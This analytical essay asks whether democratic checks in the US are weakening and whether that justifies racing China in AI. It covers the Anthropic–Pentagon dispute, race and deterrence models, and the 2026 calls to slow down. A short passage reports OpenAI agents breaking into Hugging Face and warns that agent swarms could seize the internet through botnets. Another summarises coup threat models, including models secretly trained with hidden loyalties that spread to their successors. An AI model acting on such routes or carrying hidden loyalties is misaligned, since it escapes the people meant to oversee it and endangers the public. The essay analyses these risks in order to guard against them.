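A deeper dispute concerns the constitution. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president alone controls the executive branch, so dismissing an independent official makes the government more answerable to voters. Nord and colleagues call this a fringe doctrine, which understates its legal support. The Supreme Court relied on a version of it in 2020, when it let presidents dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. For AI safety, though, the practical effect matters more than the legal theory. Fewer officials can now investigate or refuse the president without losing their jobs.

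Democracy weakened in some other countries with a stake in AI and improved in others. Nord and colleagues added the United Kingdom and Italy to their list of countries becoming less democratic, which now includes 44. V-Dem recorded a significant improvement in South Korea. China stayed in the lowest group, along with North Korea and Myanmar.

### Which American checks still work

V-Dem's component scores, which also run from 0 to 1, show where the damage is:

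| Check | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's constraints on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Courts' constraints on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of expression, including the press | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Congress matters for AI because only it can write lasting national safety rules, and because its committees can force agencies and companies to hand over documents. In 2025 it passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders, according to Nord and colleagues. V-Dem's experts also rate, from 0 to 4, how readily Congress investigates wrongdoing by the executive, and their rating fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. One party controlled the White House and both chambers, which usually makes Congress less willing to challenge the president, so the score could recover quickly if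 control changed. Congress did sometimes resist. In September 2025 the administration withheld money from the council that coordinates the government's internal inspectors, and pressure from Congress got it restored two months later.

Courts did more to check the administration. A federal judge permanently blocked an order that would have made voters prove their citizenship. Trump abandoned his attempt to deploy the National Guard in Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland after repeated defeats in court. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs, and he responded by calling the justices "fools" and imposing a new 10% tariff under another law. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration has refused to follow some court orders.

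The courts' main weakness is that they are slow. Freedom House found that many legal challenges to the administration succeeded, but that the Supreme Court often let the disputed measures continue until a final ruling. This is a particular problem for surveillance, because a system can keep collecting data until the court rules.

Inspectors general audit government departments from the inside, and they may be the only independent officials who can examine a classified AI programme. Trump removed 18 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. The next month he fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers. The Justice Department also cut its political corruption unit from 36 career lawyers to two.

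In May 2025 an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates agreed to carry out a $2 billion transaction in a digital currency. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy had created the company that issues the currency. Weeks later the administration scrapped a rule limiting sales of the advanced computer chips used for AI and struck a deal to give the Emirates, a closed autocracy, access to them. Freedom House describes an apparent conflict of interest but offers no proof that one deal was made in exchange for the other. The administration also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to sell the chips. It had just weakened the kind of watchdog that would investigate which reasons mattered.

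Freedom House still considers the press free, but journalists work under more pressure. The head of the federal broadcasting regulator threatened the licences of companies whose content he disliked. Assaults on journalists rose from fewer than 90 in 2024 to 188 in 2025, mostly at protests over immigration enforcement, while arrests of journalists fell from about 50 to 35. New limits on reporters with access to the Defense Department matter most for AI, because outsiders already struggle to learn about military systems. Reporting on AI companies looks healthier, and Reuters' work on the hijacked German website is one example.

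V-Dem rates elections only in years when they are held, so its 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. Freedom House also gave that vote full marks, but took a point off the electoral rules, partly because politicians redraw districts to favor their own party. More worryingly, it reports that the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, ended 2025 with two members. Most of the commission's actions need four votes. AI companies and investors were building up large election funds at the time.

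### The fight over Claude and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested nearly all of these checks at once. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The government demanded permission for any lawful use and, when the company refused, tried to exclude it from defence work.

The dispute began with negotiations over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its usage restrictions except two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private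 industry, on the grounds that Anthropic was essential to national security. He also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" instead, meaning a supplier too dangerous to use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is indispensable and the other that it is a hazard.

Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reports. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

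The government's case starts from the chain of command. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because laws and military policy already covered them (Canadian Lawyer, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but the military can't plan around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

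Anthropic thought existing law wasn't enough. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In court, the company argued mainly that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company said the same could happen to any contractor whose views the government dislikes.

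Both the government and Anthropic can claim to be defending democracy. An elected government should decide how its military fights, and a company that vetoes lawful orders has a power nobody voted to give it. But the government wanted permission for any use the law allowed, and Congress had passed few laws in this area. In February 2026 no federal statute banned fully autonomous weapons. If Congress had already set limits, Anthropic would have had less reason to write its own into a contract.

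Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases, which went different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the label under one law |
| April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the label under the other law, but speed up the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin permanently blocks the first label |
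| 25 September | Washington | Judges uphold the second label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). The Washington judges were considering a 2018 procurement law that the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform authorised tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according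 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the other case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal. So neither the ruling against one label nor the ruling that left the other in place is final.

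The military didn't wait for the courts. Officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's formal decision, with less than a week left in the 180-day removal period. Even a complete victory in court wouldn't bring the military back as a customer, since Lin accepted that it has wide latitude in choosing its suppliers.

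The courts have therefore protected Anthropic's right to disagree more than the limits it wanted. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within a day of Hegseth's deadline. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, though it said its contract still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. A company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy from a competitor.

### Do voters get the AI rules they want?

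In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, but no federal law requires this. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a 2023 order by Joe Biden that had made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government. Trump's own order of June 2026 relies on companies to volunteer.

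Congress has acted on narrower problems, as in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Its clearest response to public opinion on AI came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. California and New York later passed the kind of rules that Congress hadn't.

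*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure whose preferences shape US policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated how much support the change had among people with middle incomes and people with high incomes, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

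Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people seemed to predict policy fairly well when considered alone. When their model also included the affluent and interest groups, the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero (0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). They concluded that ordinary people get what they want mostly when richer people want it too.

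Critics have reanalysed the same data. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In 2015 Omar Bashir argued that the original model was likely to understate ordinary people's influence, because it had to separate the effects of two groups with very similar views. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out much of what decides policy.

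This debate applies only partly to AI, because there is little sign that rich Americans want weaker AI rules than everyone else. The more important difference is between the public and parts of the industry. Critics mostly attacked the comparison between income groups, so the finding about interest groups has held up better.

Gilens and Page also found that the American system resists change in general. Even changes that about 80% of the public favoured happened only 43% of the time. The lack of a federal AI safety law is therefore not strong evidence that AI companies have captured Congress. It could result from the usual slowness of American lawmaking, made worse by how rarely the House of Representatives now votes. According to Freedom House, it held fewer votes in 2025 than in any year since 2001 except 2020.

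The AI industry is trying to influence Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants light national rules in place of state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

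These sums are small beside the roughly $16 billion spent on the 2024 elections. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, spent over $280 million on that campaign, though AI policy probably wasn't his main reason. But money has more influence in primaries, where few people vote and most know little about the candidates. It may also work mainly by frightening politicians. A legislator who sees a colleague under attack might quietly drop a bill, and studies of election results would not detect that.

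Pew Research Center finds that roughly seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works. If elections are slow to turn public caution about AI into rules, an important part of the case for democratic leadership is weaker than it looks. The states and the Senate's 99–1 vote show that this part of the case hasn't disappeared.

### How AI could weaken the checks

AI may also reduce governments' dependence on the people they govern. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why democracies arose, and several hold that rulers shared power because they needed something from their people. States that wanted mass armies found it easier to recruit soldiers if they gave them the vote, and industries that needed educated workers had to bargain with them. If AI could fight and work in people's place, rulers would have less reason to keep sharing power. The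 history is open to dispute, since countries that became democracies were changing in many ways at once. The argument is still troubling because democracy could weaken this way without anyone planning a takeover.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about people who plan a coup. Like repression, a coup has so far needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but within hours legislators got inside and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

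AI systems that did those soldiers' jobs might simply obey. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

1. A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
2. Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve a particular person. The model then spreads through the government and the military, and may pass the hidden loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
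3. A few people gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

No such coup has happened, and all three routes need AI that people trust with a great deal of power. The first route is the easiest to imagine, since governments are already bringing AI into their armed forces. It would also need weapons that can fire without a person's consent, which is one of the two uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" is not a demand for personal loyalty, but it is easier to keep people in control of weapons now than to restore that control after an army has reorganised around machines. The danger is greatest wherever the most capable AI is, so a democracy that leads in AI would have more to fear from its own leaders.

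Evidence from China shows a slower process that has already begun. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of protests. Places that had seen unrest later bought more of the technology. To test whether it reduced protest, the economists used the fact that people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased protests less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts also went on to produce more new software, including products for private customers.

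The study covers only recorded protests, and it can't fully separate the effect of the cameras from that of other police actions at the same time. The weather comparison makes coincidence unlikely, though. In a later paper on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. Governments whose checks are already failing may therefore be the most eager to buy it.

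*From Democracies to Autocracies* examines six systems in use under different kinds of government:

| System | Where | Purpose | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it after bias audits |
| Flock Safety cameras | Over 6,000 US cities | Reading number plates | Police logged vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
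| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, and no specific law governs them |
| Lavender | Gaza | Picking targets for the Israeli military | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target; the military says that they verify targets |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying for the metro by face | The authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |
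| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | It combines medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs and flags people for detention |

The paper concludes that regime type doesn't fully explain which systems have features that help authoritarian rule. Unenforced safeguards and databases that merge many kinds of records turned up in democracies too. That is a useful warning, but the study focused on features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later research, so it can't show that regime type is unimportant. Its cases suggest that regime type matters a good deal. A faulty Dutch algorithm was audited and shut down, while a payment system in Moscow led to arrests.

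### Can weakened checks recover?

Some safeguards could be put in place before a crisis. Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies and governments to adopt firm rules against using AI for a coup, and to make government AI systems obey the law instead of any one official. They also propose that auditors search models for hidden loyalties and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* advises developers to assume that governments will find new uses for whatever they build. It also recommends limits in the software itself, because the police and military users in its cases bypassed written procedures.

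A leader who wants a personally loyal army won't adopt such rules, so they have to be in place before such a leader takes power. They might appeal to both American parties, since each has reason to fear what the other could do with obedient machines. But a requirement to obey the law protects people only if the law is good enough. Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, were arguing about uses that the law might well allow.

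Weakened democracies have often recovered. Nord and colleagues list ten countries that are now regaining democracy after a decline, five of which reversed the decline before their democracy collapsed. In Brazil, voters replaced Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and a court later convicted him over an attempted coup. In 2023, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the country's democratic checks. Mauritius became an autocracy on V-Dem's scale in 2023 and was a democracy again by 2025, after the opposition won an election.

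A democracy in decline has poor odds of avoiding a period without effective checks but fairly good odds of getting them back. Von Knebel cites research showing that only a fifth of democracies avoid collapse once a decline begins. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), by Nord and other V-Dem researchers, found that 73% of declines over the past 30 years eventually turned into recoveries. Both figures can be right because the second includes countries whose democracy collapsed and later returned, as well as autocracies that became less harsh.

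Countries can often bear a temporary loss of democratic checks, but AI makes the length of that loss more important. Poland's democratic decline lasted eight years, and its democracy score is still below its 2015 level. In the eight years to 2026, AI went from programs that struggled to write a coherent page to agents that can break into another company's systems. A government free of checks for that long could build a surveillance system, or hand over much of its army to machines, before voters had a fair chance to remove it.

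Most of the recent recoveries began with an election, so the strength of American elections matters more than the damage to Congress. V-Dem's next report will include its first rating of American elections since 2024, based on the midterms of November 2026. But in all these recoveries, rulers still needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, so they are a better guide to the next few years than to a time when AI can do those jobs.

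## Does a preference for democratic leadership justify racing?

A preference for democratic leadership alone doesn't justify racing. A person can want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China and still think they should build advanced AI more slowly. The decision depends on how much racing would improve a democracy's chances of leading, how much danger it would add, and how bad an autocratic victory would be. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including some who had warned about China for years, called for a slower pace. President Trump refused, citing China.

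### Policies built around a race

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The White House compared competition over AI to the space race and predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer rules for developers and exports of American AI systems to allies. The White House also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding.

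Some of the plan's actions concern safety. The White House asked agencies to fund research on understanding and controlling AI models, to test the strongest models for national security risks, and to make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. These measures take developers little time. Racing conflicts with safety when a safety measure would delay a model by months, and the plan doesn't require any company to accept such a delay.

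Export controls are another way to compete, because they slow the rival. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and tightened the limits in later years. Feith (2026) argued at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June that America must win the AI race with China and that the controls are essential to keeping its advantages. Anthropic credits democracies' lead in computing power to American and allied innovation and to these controls, which both parties have supported.

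Chinese executives have given some evidence that export controls on chips work. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Executives who want subsidies from Beijing have a reason to stress the shortage, but his complaints are consistent with the large gap in spending on computing power between American and Chinese developers.

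The United States hasn't applied the controls consistently. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it let them resume. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the reversal was "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). Lutnick had defended the sales as a way to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both sides wanted the United States to win, so that shared goal couldn't settle whether to sell the chips.

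### Is China racing towards the same goal?

China's leaders also want to lead in AI, and their 2017 national plan set 2030 as the target date. Their more recent targets are for how widely AI is used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus" guidelines that aim for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models months behind the best American ones.

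Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang has said DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company aimed to go further and develop superintelligence.

Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models that are cheap to run, which Brookings, another Washington think tank, attributes to export controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital. The companies might be doing what Beijing wants, or all they can with the chips they have. Export controls therefore make it harder to know whether China would race without them.

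Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government dash for superintelligence, although the idea had become a powerful argument in Washington. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and may persuade each side to start racing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the idea of a race in which whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins everything.

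The public record shows a broad competition for technological leadership, but only weak signs of a Chinese state project to build superintelligence first. It's true that governments don't announce their most important military programmes, and that China could change its aims quickly if AI looked decisive, but neither point is evidence that such a project is under way. The public record makes it less likely that a modest American slowdown would hand China a decisive victory, though it doesn't show that China would slow down too.

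### What a simple calculation can settle

The reasoning is easier to check with numbers. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, and let q be the chance that a democracy wins. Let d be the value of a democratic win and v the value of an autocratic one, and count a catastrophe as worth 0. The expected value of a policy is then:

(1 − r) × (qd + (1 − q)v)

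The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average value of the possible winners. Suppose that racing makes a democratic win more likely but also makes catastrophe more likely:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe (r) | Chance that the democracy wins (q) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64d + 0.16v |
| Slowing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54d + 0.36v |

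In this example, racing raises the chance of a democratic victory by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of an autocratic one by 20, and any other outcome is worth nothing. Racing is therefore better only if a democratic victory is worth more than twice as much as an autocratic one. If a democratic victory is worth 1 and an autocratic one 0.5, both policies have an expected value of 0.72, so a person who holds those values has no reason to prefer racing. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

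The value of a democratic win depends partly on democratic checks. If they weaken, d falls, and racing becomes less attractive:

| Value of a democratic win (d) | Value of an autocratic win (v) | Racing | Slowing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Slowing |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | Slowing |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.65 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Racing |
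| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Equal |

V-Dem's score for American liberal democracy fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. The index doesn't measure the value of an American victory in AI, so it would be a mistake to put the score directly into the formula. But a fall of that size in d would change the answer for anyone close to the break-even point. People who think an autocratic victory would be terrible can still favour racing even after checks on the American government have weakened considerably.

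The two chances matter at least as much as the two values. If racing raised the risk of catastrophe to 0.3, it would be better only if an autocratic win were worth less than about a tenth of a democratic one. If racing raised the risk above 0.325, slowing would be better even if an autocratic win were worth nothing. With the forecasting panel's risk estimates of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, and the same chances of winning, racing is better as long as an autocratic win is worth less than about four-fifths of a democratic one.

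The case for racing is stronger for people who give an autocratic win a negative value because they think a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be worse than a catastrophe. The formula also uses the same probability of catastrophe whoever wins, while supporters of democratic leadership think democracies would be safer. Adding 0.1 to the risk when an autocracy wins moves the break-even point only from 0.50 to 0.56, because the added risk applies only when the democracy loses.

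The better policy in this comparison can still be reckless. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, discuss the Cold War approach to risk of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the risk were spread evenly over ten years, racing in the example would carry about 220 times the risk Starr's limit allows, and slowing about 105 times.

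Starr also thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let the public's representatives decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have used the supposed arms race with China to take over that decision, especially in military AI. If they are right, racing weakens public control over risk, which is one reason to want a democracy to win. However, they reject the idea of an AI arms race and regard talk of existential risk as speculative, so they would object to the calculation as well as to the race.

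### How racing adds danger

The risk of racing is an input to the calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models how that risk could arise when teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level.

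A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If a democratic win is worth 1 and an autocratic win is worth v, enmity is 1 − v, so an autocratic win worth 0.5 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by an amount L. The leader's safety level, s, then follows in four steps:

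1. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety below s − L.
2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − L to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), so the second team will try to overtake whenever s is greater than L divided by e.
4. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to L divided by e, or to 1 if that is lower.

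With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can choose complete safety.

In the model, the more each side dreads the other's victory, the more safety both will give up to prevent it. The expected-value formula leaves out this effect of preferring one winner. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that information about everyone's capabilities increases it, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows how little safety it has to give up to win.

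Unlike the teams in this model, real developers release many systems, learn from failures and lose customers when a product misbehaves. Some safety work also makes a system more useful. The model therefore exaggerates the pressure to cut corners on preventing faults that users notice. It fits better when the main danger is one that customers wouldn't notice until too late.

Katzke and Futerman attack the case for racing from inside. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They then argue that both assumptions count against a race to superintelligence:

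- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished.
- AI would have to improve extremely fast to be decisive, and fast improvement is when people are most likely to lose control of it.
- Anyone who controlled an AI strong enough to defeat other great powers could also overpower the courts and legislature at home.

In the earlier calculation, where an autocratic win was worth 0.3 and a democratic one 1, racing scored 0.69 and slowing scored 0.65. If the secrecy and haste of a race reduced the value of a democratic win to 0.9, racing would score 0.62, while slowing would still score 0.65.

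Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better however much the country trusted its rival. Inspections could therefore resolve a trust dilemma by making each side surer that the other will hold back.

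This conclusion depends on that payoff for racing alone. A leader who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous, or who expects to control it, would put the value above 4 and face a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also thought inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That looks less likely now, since companies sell the same frontier models that they use to help develop the next ones. Katzke and Futerman object only to a race for superintelligence, and they accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without such a race.

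### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They also opposed an American crash programme to build superintelligence, and expected China to sabotage it or steal the results. But they hoped the threat of sabotage could create stability, because a great power has little reason to attempt dominance if it knows the others will disrupt the attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

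Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors combined the deterrent threat of sabotage with tight control over chips and models, to keep them from terrorists, and with investment in chip manufacturing and military AI. Their plan therefore lets a democracy compete hard as long as it doesn't try for a decisive lead.

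Deterrence of this kind is harder than nuclear deterrence. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can then retaliate, but to stop a rival's superintelligence it has to act beforehand, on uncertain intelligence about the rival's private computers. It could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one because the breakthrough came from better software. Copies of a model stored elsewhere might also survive an attack. Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of such attacks mainly as a possible cause of war.

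If the threat works, though, it weakens the case for racing, because China would disrupt the project before it could produce a decisive American victory. Racing would then do less to raise the chance of one. Suppose racing brought that chance to only 0.65 instead of 0.8, while slowing still gave 0.6. Slowing would then have the higher expected value as long as the value of an autocratic win is zero or more.

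### Can a lead buy time for safety?

The most persuasive defence of racing is Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors supports this, since in it the leader is safer when its lead is larger.

By slowing down, a country that leads in AI can gain only as much extra time for safety work as the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed, while China carries on as before. China closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. American developers would have made the same progress in seven months at full speed, so they gain seven months for safety work. Stopping completely for seven months would gain the same amount. The lower estimates of the present gap would give them about four months.

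A country's lead in AI would last longer if its rival depended on its work. Chinese developers learn from American research and train some models on the output of American ones, so a slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Export controls and better protection against theft could lengthen the lead as well. These measures improve a democracy's chance of winning without faster development, so they are easier to justify than racing. But Chinese leaders may be less willing to trust a country that is trying to hold them back, which would make diplomacy harder.

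The harder problem is that several American companies share the lead, and one that slowed down to work on safety could lose customers to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agreed in July that they might soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory could realistically do so alone. Competition laws also limit what rivals may agree to do.

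A government could solve this by imposing the same limits on every company, but only if it were willing to give up some of its lead. A government that sees staying ahead as the goal has no reason to do that, so even a comfortable lead would not add any safety.

### The turn of September 2026

Amodei had long doubted that a slowdown was possible, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In June his company, Anthropic, still thought that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change which laboratory led. According to Quartz (2026), it wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Fortune reported that by the end of July Amodei had signed the AI workers' statement on slowing development, as had the chief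 scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further soon afterwards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but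 he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Other leaders responded within days:

| Who | Date | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September | Outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company; common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies; coordination with authoritarian governments where possible |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12 September | Agreed, and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment |
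| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 12 September | Agreed with the call to slow down |
| Donald Trump, US president | 13 September | No slowdown; guardrails are possible, but the United States must keep its lead over China |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 15 September | No slowdown; competition already gives companies a reason to build safely |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | 16 September | A meeting with the major AI companies on how public authorities can support a slower pace; joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verification |

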